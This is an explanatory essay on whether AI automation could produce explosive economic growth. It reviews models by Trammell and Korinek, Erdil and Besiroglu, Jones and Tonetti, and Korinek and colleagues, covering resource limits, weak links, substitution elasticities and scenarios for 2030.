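Because nobody can manufacture more land, Trammell and Korinek keep the share of land and other natural resources at 5 percent of income, so automation raises capital's share to 95 percent. In the task model, long-run growth is g/(1−α), where g is technology growth and α is capital's share, so technology growth of 1.33 percent a year gives long-run growth of about 27 percent. But the economy would approach that rate very slowly. With 20 percent of income saved, 5 percent depreciation and capital initially worth three years of output, growth would start at 3 percent and take about 70 years to reach 10 percent. If land is harder to replace than this model assumes, its share of income rises and growth eventually stops.

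Energy use could grow a lot before reaching a physical limit. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the earth's surface. But an economy that doubled its energy use every year would reach that amount in about 12 years. Switching to nuclear power wouldn't remove the limit, since all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can shed only so much extra heat without warming.

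Oil would run short much sooner. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that about half of all recoverable oil has already been extracted and that the rest could support roughly one doubling of the world's capital. Coal is plentiful, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and four-hour batteries, at the costs projected for 2030, would cut maximum growth from 0.79 to 0.45 a year, before counting any construction delays. The table above allows for a fall only to 0.70 in its row for costlier mining and fuel, which is supposed to cover this switch. Binder also agrees with a reader that four hours of storage wouldn't be enough. Elsewhere he gives a doubling time closer to two years than one, which is therefore the better figure for an economy without fossil fuels, and consumption would lengthen it further.

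Better technology could loosen the energy limit. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder sketches a solar power system, built to last only a year, that would take about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. The system relies on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, so it belongs to a more optimistic case than the yearly doubling.

Metals are a smaller problem, at least for the first few doublings. Copper is the most troublesome of the metals industry uses in bulk, because miners have already worked through the richest ores. Mining a tonne would take about 1.4 times as much capital as it does today if the economy doubled and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. But mining is only about 1 percent of US output, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce maximum growth by about 0.02 a year.

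### How much people would save

Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Binder thinks they would save much more once extra factories no longer stood idle for want of workers. A common way to estimate the change is the Ramsey rule, which describes how patient people would spread consumption over time:

growth = (return on capital after depreciation − impatience) / η

Impatience is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they get richer. Most estimates of η are between 1 and 2. Impatience of 10 percent a year and an η of 1.5 roughly reproduce the last row of Binder's table, where consumption about halves the growth rate.

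Lower saving would slow growth but wouldn't necessarily prevent a large rise. Binder finds that even if people consumed 80 percent of output, utilities would double in under six years, ignoring construction delays. Trammell and Korinek show that the return on capital keeps rising as A does, and that saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth accelerating unless people become ever less willing to postpone consumption as they get richer.

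Demand for all this output is less certain. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only a little over three doublings. He also expects people to want new things, and companies and countries to reinvest heavily to keep up with rivals. Military competition could absorb almost any amount of machinery. Fast growth beyond the first decade may depend more on such competition than on ordinary consumer demand.

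### The objections as they stood in 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed nine objections to growth of 30 percent a year or more and criticised many of them for lacking numbers. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They judged that shortages of land, energy or capital were unlikely to prevent such growth. Built-up land covered about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and China had already grown by 10 percent a year for long periods.

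They also made a version of the automated production argument that assumes no technological progress. In it, growth exceeds 30 percent a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. They estimated the cost at $15,000, so a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. But the estimate left out the cost of robot bodies, and it depended on how much computing it takes to match a human brain. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assumed, a digital worker costs $150,000 and the saving rate would have to be 100 percent.

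Binder has since filled some of the gaps in this argument by including the cost of robots and by using industry data instead of the comparison with China as evidence of how fast capital can grow. His figures support Erdil and Besiroglu's view that physical shortages wouldn't block explosive growth. But they also suggest that explosive growth wouldn't start immediately, since growth during the first doubling would probably be below 30 percent a year.

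It is uncertain whether regulation would prevent explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu thought it unlikely, because the rewards for allowing automation would be so large. They cited Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery and skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until its repeal in the 1840s. Binder likewise expects production to move to wherever governments permit it. The textile comparison is imperfect, because smuggling a machine is much easier than hiding an industry that doubles in size every year or two.

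The objection that some tasks will resist automation for decades has gained the most support. Erdil and Besiroglu thought that it, like other objections, was unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because automating the last tasks would remove the last bottlenecks and so raise output the most. Jones and Tonetti have since used the history of automation in US industries to estimate how much the tasks still done by people would slow growth.

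## The case that unautomated tasks hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti argue that automation has produced most of US productivity growth since 1950, but that further automation, including by AI, will probably raise growth only slowly. Both claims rest on the idea that output is limited by weak links, the tasks that people still do at their old pace. Once machines do a task well, doing it even better adds little. In Charles Jones's example, a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must still decide which matrix to invert.

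Their numbers have changed from draft to draft. Unless another date is given, the numbers here come from Jones and Tonetti's draft of 29 March 2026, in which they warn that the numbers may change again. A newer version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), came out on 23 November through the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation. Charles Jones joined the AI company Anthropic after the March draft. He has been a paid employee there, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June, according to the author's note in Jones's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his essay on AI and the economy.

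### Where past growth came from

Jones and Tonetti split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline is the growth an economy would have if machines improved no faster than people. It combines people's improvement at their tasks with anything that raises output across the board, such as better product quality. The machines' lead is how much faster they improve than people, in percentage points a year. This lead adds to growth only in proportion to capital's share of income, because that is the share of costs going to tasks that machines do.

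In US private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was at most −0.1 percent a year and the machines' lead was at least 3.6 percentage points. Capital's share averaged 0.35, so the lead contributed about 1.3 points a year to TFP growth, more than the actual total of 1.2 percent.

Jones and Tonetti find the baseline by subtraction. They start with the growth in each worker's effectiveness in production, 2.3 percent a year, and subtract the contribution of automation. When machines take over a task, the people who did it move to the remaining human tasks, where extra labour is valuable because every task is essential. With σ at 0.3, automating 1 percent of the remaining human tasks makes labour 1/(1−σ), or 1.43, percent more effective. Firms automated about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which accounts for growth of 2.4 percent a year. This is slightly more than the total,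 so none of the growth is left to attribute to people getting better at their jobs.

The official data already remove the effect of more schooling, which makes this less odd than it sounds. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

The subtraction also depends on an assumption about which tasks firms automate. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks used at least as much labour, on average, as those that remained. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, tend to be easy for machines, while tasks people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for machines. If firms had automated tasks that took little labour, automation would explain less of past growth.

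### Freezing automation in 1950

To measure how much automation mattered, Jones and Tonetti imagine that firms stopped giving machines new tasks in 1950. Machines and people keep improving at their historical rates, but every task that people did in 1950 stays with people. At least 87 percent of the TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 then disappears.

The loss is so large because machines become less important to growth as they get steadily better at a fixed list of tasks. The output of those tasks becomes abundant and cheap, and capital's share of income falls almost to zero, compared with its actual level of 42 percent in 2023. The machines' lead is still 3.6 points, but it adds almost nothing to growth because it is multiplied by capital's tiny share.

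A freeze on automation in 1987 would have reduced later TFP growth by at least 57 percent in motor vehicle manufacturing, at least 50 percent in both retail and software publishing, and only 20 percent in the computer industry. These losses are smaller than those from an earlier freeze partly because a later freeze affects fewer years of growth. In all cases, Jones and Tonetti assume that inventors would have kept improving machines at the same rate even though firms couldn't put them to new uses, but they acknowledge that research would presumably have shifted.

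The main estimate has changed considerably. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti found that the freeze removed essentially all TFP growth, and that machines' lead was at least 5 points. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, automation accounted for around half of past economic growth.

### A history of automation by ChatGPT

No statistical agency records which tasks machines took over and when, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that already existed in 1950. For car making, the examples in the instructions include assembling engines, installing windshields and managing the factory. They then had the model estimate how far firms had automated each task in each decade.

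By this count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, yet labour still earned 58 percent of income in 2023. The two 2023 figures are compatible if σ is below one, because the tasks left to people are then scarce and therefore well paid.

In January, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "key 'weak link' in our results so far". In March, they tested what would happen if the true rate of automation were half the rate ChatGPT gave.

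| Private business, 1950–2023 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth per year, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost in a 1950 freeze, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | – |

A loss of 134 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The choice of σ changes the size of automation's contribution, but it is large in all three columns. Halving the automation rate weakens the historical claim far more, because the baseline could then explain nearly all of past growth, and machines need hardly have improved faster than people. Their lead could still be larger, since 0.1 is a minimum, but the data would no longer show it. The historical claim is therefore only as reliable as a chatbot's judgment of how many tasks needed a worker,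 for example in a 1957 car factory. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary.

### Infinite productivity in some tasks

The case for slow growth in the future relies less on ChatGPT and more on a formula derived by Jones and Tonetti. It gives how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. Its only inputs are σ and s, the share of total costs that those tasks account for today.

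Put the tasks that machines will perfect into one group, X₁, and all others into another, X₂, with weights a and 1−a:

Y^ρ = a X₁^ρ + (1−a) X₂^ρ, with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

In a competitive economy, each group's share of costs equals its term divided by the total. The second term is therefore (1−s)Y^ρ. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so X₁^ρ shrinks to zero as X₁ grows without limit. Only the second term is left, and new output to the power ρ equals 1−s times old output to the power ρ. Raising both sides to the power 1/ρ gives

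new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of labour's share, or one third of GDP, goes to all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer.

| Gain in output from infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
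| Half of all labour (s = one third) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

The March draft gives 18 percent, but the formula gives 19. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is one, so the gain for a small sector is about equal to its current share of costs. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite, however small the sector. Most of the disagreement about AI and growth could therefore be about the value of σ, which economists have measured only roughly.

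The 19 percent is also a short-run figure. The formula holds the other tasks constant, so displaced workers do nothing afterwards. If all of them moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, the same model would give a gain of 48 percent at σ = 0.3. If firms then invested enough to keep capital in proportion to output, output would reach 2.7 times its old level. An economy might not get that far, because many displaced workers would lack the skills for the remaining tasks, as when an accountant has to become an electrician. But 19 percent is too low for any period long enough for people to change jobs.

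### Two simulations of the future

To model how growth would develop beyond a one-off gain, as machines take over more tasks each year, Jones and Tonetti add an ideas production function with returns to research, r, of one third. The economy pays for research out of its output, so automating production also makes research cheaper. New ideas make machines much better but improve people by only 0.5 percent a year. As machines improve, they become cheaper than people at one task after another, which raises output and pays for more research.

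They run the model with two speeds of progress. In the first, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in private business generally, which is 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the second, they improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 points faster than people. Each version has three scenarios for automation. Under full automation, machines take over every task by some date. Under incomplete automation, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. In the baseline, which falls between these two, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

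| | As in business generally | As in computers |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later, baseline case | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030, 9.6% by 2040 |
| Full automation | Infinite output, but not for at least 75 years | Infinite output before 2060 |
| Baseline case | Rises very slowly towards 19% | Infinite output before 2060 |
| Incomplete automation | Rises, then falls towards 0.5% | Rises, then falls towards 0.5% |

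If machines improve as they do in business generally, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth. The January draft put the gain at 19 percent. The three long-run outcomes look the same for the next 75 years, although capital's share of income eventually rises to 100 percent in one, falls to zero in another and stays near today's level in the third. An economist therefore could not tell from growth figures in 2060 whether humans would always do some tasks.

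The computer version is deliberately extreme and starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the long-run US rate. Even so, weak links delay the growth explosion by about 40 years.

Whether growth explodes in the baseline case depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Explosion requires Φ above one. Their rule of thumb is

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / output growth

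where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. For business generally, this is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1, and the full calculation gives 0.95. For computers it is about 2.

Long-run growth in the business version is very uncertain because Φ, at 0.95, is so close to one. By the same rule of thumb, raising σ to 0.5 would lift Φ to 1.3, and growth would explode. Halving ChatGPT's automation rate would lower Φ to about 0.6, and long-run growth would be little more than 1 percent a year instead of 19. In the January draft, Φ was above one. The prediction of a slow start has held up better through these revisions than any prediction of long-run growth.

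### Weak links inside research

AI labs and drug companies also have weak links. AI might find a promising cancer compound in an afternoon, but the compound still has to be tested in cells, animals and people. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines (including microscopes as well as AI). He finds that a small improvement in the machines speeds up research in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines account for 20 percent of spending, making them 1 percent more productive speeds up research by 0.2 percent.

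That share falls when machines get better at tasks they already do, because the team needs to spend less on those tasks, and the next improvement then helps less. The share rises when machines take over new tasks. A lab whose AI kept getting better at coding but learned nothing else would therefore gain less and less from each new model.

Benjamin Jones's equations also imply a ceiling. If machines did tasks that now take a share s of the budget, and did them perfectly at no cost, research would speed up by a factor of

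(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

The exponent is larger than in Jones and Tonetti's formula because the team can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks. With σ at 0.5, perfecting half of the work makes research 4 times as fast, and perfecting 90 percent makes it 100 times as fast. With σ at 0.3, the figures are 2.7 and 27. These accelerations are large, but even an infinitely intelligent AI couldn't exceed them while people did the rest of the work.

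Benjamin Jones takes wages and the price of machines as given. That is reasonable for a single lab, or for research as a whole, which makes up about 3 percent of the economy. But if AI transformed many industries at once, wages and machine prices would change.

### Estimates of σ

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. Nobody has directly measured substitution between all the tasks in an economy, so they rely on a large literature about how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues reviewed that literature and favour an average of 0.3. Oberfield and Raval estimate values between 0.5 and 0.7, and Young finds 0.4 to 0.5.

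Jones and Tonetti treat the published estimates as upper limits on σ, the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can buy more of what machines already make, or they can give machines some tasks that people used to do. σ measures only the first response, but the published estimates may include both, so σ should be lower than those estimates.

They also look at what the economy pays for computing power. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen enormously. A falling share is what we would expect if the elasticity of substitution is below one, since an input's share then shrinks as it becomes more abundant.

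Both kinds of evidence favour a σ below one, but they are too imprecise to show how large the gains from automation would be. Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7 hardly matters when capital becomes 10 percent cheaper, but if machines became infinitely productive in a third of the economy, the gain would be 19 percent at 0.3 and 158 percent at 0.7. The computer data also come mostly from a period when computers couldn't do the work of a programmer or an analyst. They show how well more calculation substitutes for other tasks, but AI may change which tasks computers can do.

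A low σ also means that breakdowns can reduce output sharply. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, cites figures from Jones and Tonetti via the economics blog Marginal Revolution. In these figures, making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times as productive raises output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive cuts output by 68 percent at once. The task model gives a fall of 68 percent with σ at 0.2 and 39 percent with σ at 0.3, so the figures probably come from a later calculation with a lower σ than the March draft's. Charles Jones concludes that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its risks forward, because someone using AI to hack the financial system would need to break only one link.

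A fall of that size is believable for electricity or payments, but not for most other things worth 1 percent of GDP. A country that lost nine-tenths of its restaurant meals, for example, wouldn't lose 39 percent of its output. A single low σ for all tasks therefore probably exaggerates how essential many of them are. Growth depends on whether the tasks that are hardest for machines are essential, like electricity, or less so, like restaurant meals.

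### What the simulations leave out

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds the account of past growth very reasonable but doubts it will change the minds of people who expect AI to transform the economy. He was responding to the January draft, and most of his criticisms are about what the model leaves out.

One assumption is that inventors can't choose which tasks to work on, so new ideas raise productivity across all of them. In practice, inventors would focus on the bottlenecks because the rewards are greater there. This objection has some force, but past automation already reflects that incentive. Firms have always had good reason to mechanise the labour that cost them most, yet by ChatGPT's count they automated less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year.

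The missing feedback loop within AI is more serious. Jones and Tonetti treat research as a single activity that improves technology in general, so better AI can't speed up AI research in particular. Their model therefore leaves out the loops through software and chips that drive Davidson and colleagues' results. Coey suggests adding digital workers as a third input, whose number would grow through investment in AI. They would help only with tasks they could do, but they could multiply much faster than the human workforce.

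Coey also questions whether decades of data can settle how AI will behave, given how much has changed in the last three to five years. AI may raise the returns to research by helping scientists use earlier work, as Aghion and colleagues also suggest. It also often helps people with a task without taking it over, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's model a better machine never makes people better at their own tasks. If AI helps a nurse care for more patients or an electrician find a fault sooner, the weak links get stronger. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to model.

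The March draft includes a computer version of the simulation, which partly answers the complaint about relying on history because it lets machines everywhere improve much faster than they have in the past. Peter McCluskey, who heard Charles Jones speak at a conference in 2026, still thinks this is too slow. In Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), he expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest scenario he attributes to the paper and 9.6 percent in the March draft. McCluskey thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine, but even if he is right, weak links could be just as strong as Jones and Tonetti believe.

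### Outrunning the weak links

Davidson and colleagues give a similar reply. Their 13 percent threshold for explosive growth assumes that σ is one, but they find that growth can still explode with σ below one if the share of tasks that people do falls by at least 1−σ percent for every 1 percent that AI labour grows relative to human labour.

The condition comes from the same arithmetic as the growth accounting. Once AI labour is far more plentiful than human labour, the human tasks set the limit, and the effective workforce is about

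H / (1−f)^(1/(1−σ))

where H is the number of workers and f the automated share of tasks. Reducing the human share, 1−f, by 1 percent raises this limit by 1/(1−σ) percent. For the limit to rise as fast as AI labour does, the human share has to fall by 1−σ percent for each 1 percent of extra AI.

With σ at 0.3, a tenfold increase in AI labour per worker requires the human share of tasks to fall by 80 percent. The trends in AI computing and software that Davidson and colleagues cite imply roughly a tenfold increase every year, so the human share would have to fall from 50 percent to 10 percent in the first year, to 2 percent in the second and to 0.4 percent in the third. The first of those steps would take about 95 years at the historical pace of 1.7 percent a year, and 40 years at the computer industry's pace.

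Slower automation would weaken the feedback but might not end it. If the human share fell by only 0.35 percent for each 1 percent of extra AI, the effective workforce would still grow by half a percent. That might be enough for an explosion if chip research kept yielding returns as high as Davidson and colleagues assume.

Some kinds of work are being automated much faster than others. At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development led by people rather than Claude fell by about a quarter between February and August 2026. That is much faster than the historical pace of automation, although leading a piece of work isn't the same as doing all of it. The change is also happening in the research that matters most for the software loop.

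Physical work is changing far more slowly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that each year robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously couldn't. They can now do three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. But they are cost-competitive for just 0.3 percent of job tasks, and if their prices keep falling at the past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 percent. Advances in AI could speed this up, for instance by making robots useful outside controlled settings, but today's trend is far too slow to meet the condition across the economy.

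The reply fails if any task always stays human. The condition requires the human share of tasks to keep falling as long as AI labour keeps growing. If people keep even 1 percent of tasks for good, their share stops falling there, and the effective workforce reaches a ceiling however many AI workers there are. With σ below one, growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

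Jones and Tonetti say some tasks are likely to need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and playing professional sport. Better robots could eventually do the rewiring. Sport may stay human because spectators want to watch people, but an economy could grow a great deal without more sport. It would therefore be a weak link only in a model that treats every task as equally hard to replace.

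The ceiling may also be very high. If people permanently kept 5 percent of tasks and σ was 0.3, the effective workforce could grow to about 72 times what people could supply without machines. If they kept 1 percent, it could grow to about 720 times. An economy that started with half of its tasks automated would already have had a 2.7-fold increase, leaving room for nearly five more doublings in the first case and eight in the second.

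## The case for moderate growth in the next decade, and the data so far

Growth over the next ten years depends on how much work AI takes over in that time and how much cheaper it makes that work. The level output could eventually reach is a poor guide to either. Many economists expect both effects to be modest over the decade, even if AI becomes extremely capable.

### One formula, two forecasts

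In 2024 Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year and got ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, puts the two side by side:

TFP gain = exposed tasks × share worth automating × cost saving × labour share

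Exposed tasks are those AI could affect, measured by their share of GDP. Only some are worth automating, because AI may cost more than the worker. The formula is based on Hulten's theorem (1978). If costs fall slightly in one part of the economy, total productivity rises by the saving times that part's share of spending, so a 10 percent saving on something that makes up 2 percent of spending raises productivity by 0.2 percent.

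| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | 10 |

No single difference is enormous, but their effects multiply. Acemoglu would have forecast a gain of 2 percent over the decade if he had used Aghion and Bunel's figure for exposed tasks and kept his other figures the same.

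Multiplying Acemoglu's first two inputs gives about 5 percent of output. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces this low figure to a distinction between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks have a clear measure of success, so AI learns them quickly. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough, hiring the right candidate or teaching teenagers, depend heavily on context, and it may be unclear even afterwards whether someone did them well. Acemoglu expected AI to contribute little to hard tasks, and workers to move into them as the easy ones disappeared.

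Acemoglu's figure for exposed tasks now looks low. By late 2025, people were already making significant use of Claude, one of several AI assistants, on tasks that make up about 14 percent of US work, even with assistance counted at half weight. The other inputs to his estimate are harder to judge. His general view hasn't changed much. In an October exchange collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), he calls current models impressive but suspects that AI labs are building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence.

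### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to GDP, wages and jobs. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, and covers the US up to the start of 2030. It attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios.

In the model, AI can affect only the tasks of workers in cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), who make up about 62 percent of all workers. Other jobs, from electrician to care assistant, stay the same because the model leaves out advances in robotics. With σ at 0.5, the tasks still done by humans limit how much automation can raise output.

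| Assumptions for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, share of all work | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people actually use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of it AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

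When AI takes over cognitive tasks, firms need fewer cognitive workers, and some of those workers have to find other kinds of jobs. Unemployment rises in the meantime, because a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician and pay in cognitive jobs falls only gradually.

| Results in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
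| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Cognitive wage | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast, except that the same TFP gain arrives in six years instead of ten. GDP rises by more than TFP in every scenario because automation also attracts investment. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1 percent higher than it would be without AI and the capital stock is 13.8 percent larger.

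In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by a third but the labour share falls by a quarter, so total labour income is only 0.5 percent above its no-AI level. Capital income is 81 percent higher. The average wage still rises because fewer people are in work. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transferring about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers would make up for their lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The US spends about the same share of GDP on Social Security and Medicare together.

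These results depend heavily on how quickly firms can add capital. In the main version, the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. If it grew by only 1 percent, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower. If firms could get any amount of capital at today's return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher.

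How fast wages adjust mainly determines whether cognitive workers lose out through lower pay or unemployment. If their wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, their pay would be 42 percent lower than without AI, but only 2.6 percent of them would be unemployed. If wages adjusted very slowly, their pay would be 3 percent higher than without AI, but 24 percent of them would be unemployed.

Growth of 15 percent a year would be temporary, because it comes from AI's share of all work rising from about 1 percent to 30 percent in three and a half years. If AI then stopped taking over tasks, growth would fall back to little more than 2 percent once displaced workers had found jobs. In the model, if AI did all cognitive work with unlimited productivity, and capital remained as easy to obtain as it is now, output would end up about seven times as high. That is enough for roughly 15 years of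 growth at the extreme scenario's pace. Weak links in physical work therefore rule out permanent double-digit growth in this model, but not a decade of it.

### Why faster research adds so little

AI also speeds up research in these scenarios, but the effect on output by 2030 is under 1 percent even in the extreme one. Such a small effect may seem odd, since Anton Korinek also co-wrote Davidson and colleagues' paper, in which automated research can make growth explode.

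The short horizon is part of the explanation. In the model, research spending is a fixed share of GDP, so when GDP is 32 percent higher, research spending is too. The stock of ideas then grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. With returns to research, r, of about 0.35, the extra spending would eventually make the stock about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 percent larger.

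Research is also hard to automate in this model because it uses the same mix of goods and services as the rest of the economy, and much of that mix comes from physical work that AI doesn't do. The model doesn't separately represent automated software labs, which need little besides computers.

The largest difference is that the scenarios leave out the feedback loops through software and chips that drive Davidson and colleagues' results. In them, new ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI or automate more tasks. Korinek and colleagues set AI's progress in advance, including any gains from AI improving itself. If automated labs produced much better AI by 2029, the economy would move from something like the substantial scenario towards the extreme one, but the line for research would barely change.

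The two papers are therefore compatible. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of research effects is probably a lower bound, and the figure of under 1 percent is not evidence against a feedback loop inside AI labs.

### What double-digit growth would require

In September 2026, the economists Moll and Imas argued in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that GDP growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though not a forecast. They hold this view even though they accept that AI capabilities are exploding, and they cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that the explosion has begun.

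They recommend thinking about the level of income before its growth rate. For income to double in 15 years, growth must average 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, it would have to average about 6 percent over the next ten for income to double by year 15.

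This is a useful check on loose predictions, but it mainly shows how strange the result would be and can't rule it out. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory permits double-digit growth, and they show that an extended textbook model produces it once capital replaces labour. Their case depends on five assumptions that they say must all hold.

The most important assumption behind forecasts of explosive growth is that automation is fast and spreads across the whole economy. Many AI forecasters reply that it doesn't have to spread very far. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports results from a simulation called GATE, in which growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating closer to 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The extreme scenario is similar, with growth of 15 percent when AI does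 30 percent of the work. The two sides thus disagree more about how soon automation on that scale will happen than about what it would do.

Another assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. This matters because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending when they calculate real GDP growth. If AI services made up 10 percent of spending and grew by 50 percent a year, they would add 5 points to GDP growth. If they became so cheap that they made up only 2 percent, the same growth would add 1 point. Spending would shift towards things AI can't fully produce, among which Moll and Imas list messy jobs, goods whose value lies in a human relationship, and scarce physical inputs. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that organisations and politics may be slow to adapt.

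The best reply to Moll and Imas is that AI's share of spending need not shrink if AI keeps moving into new kinds of work. The extreme scenario already includes a shift in spending away from automated tasks, since σ is 0.5, and it leaves all physical work to people. Growth still reaches 15 percent because AI takes on new tasks faster than the old ones shrink as a share of spending. Their argument is strong if AI only gets better at writing software, but much weaker if it moves on to law, accounting and management.

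Somebody must also buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. Many people worry that workers who lose their jobs will stop buying things, so automation will shrink the economy. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, from Imas's newsletter Ghosts of Electricity, found that economists' papers on AI and growth didn't discuss such a collapse in demand. The usual answer is that the income workers lose goes to the owners of capital, and demand holds up if they spend or invest it. But the extreme scenario would take very high investment, because it requires a capital stock 56 percent larger by 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues leave out the possibility that layoffs reduce spending and so cause more layoffs, which makes their results too optimistic on this point.

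AI companies are investing as if they expected a boom. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a model in which their spending plans, if rational, imply that GDP will be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030. The brief treats the low end as the most useful guide, because the higher figures depend on further productivity booms that may not happen.

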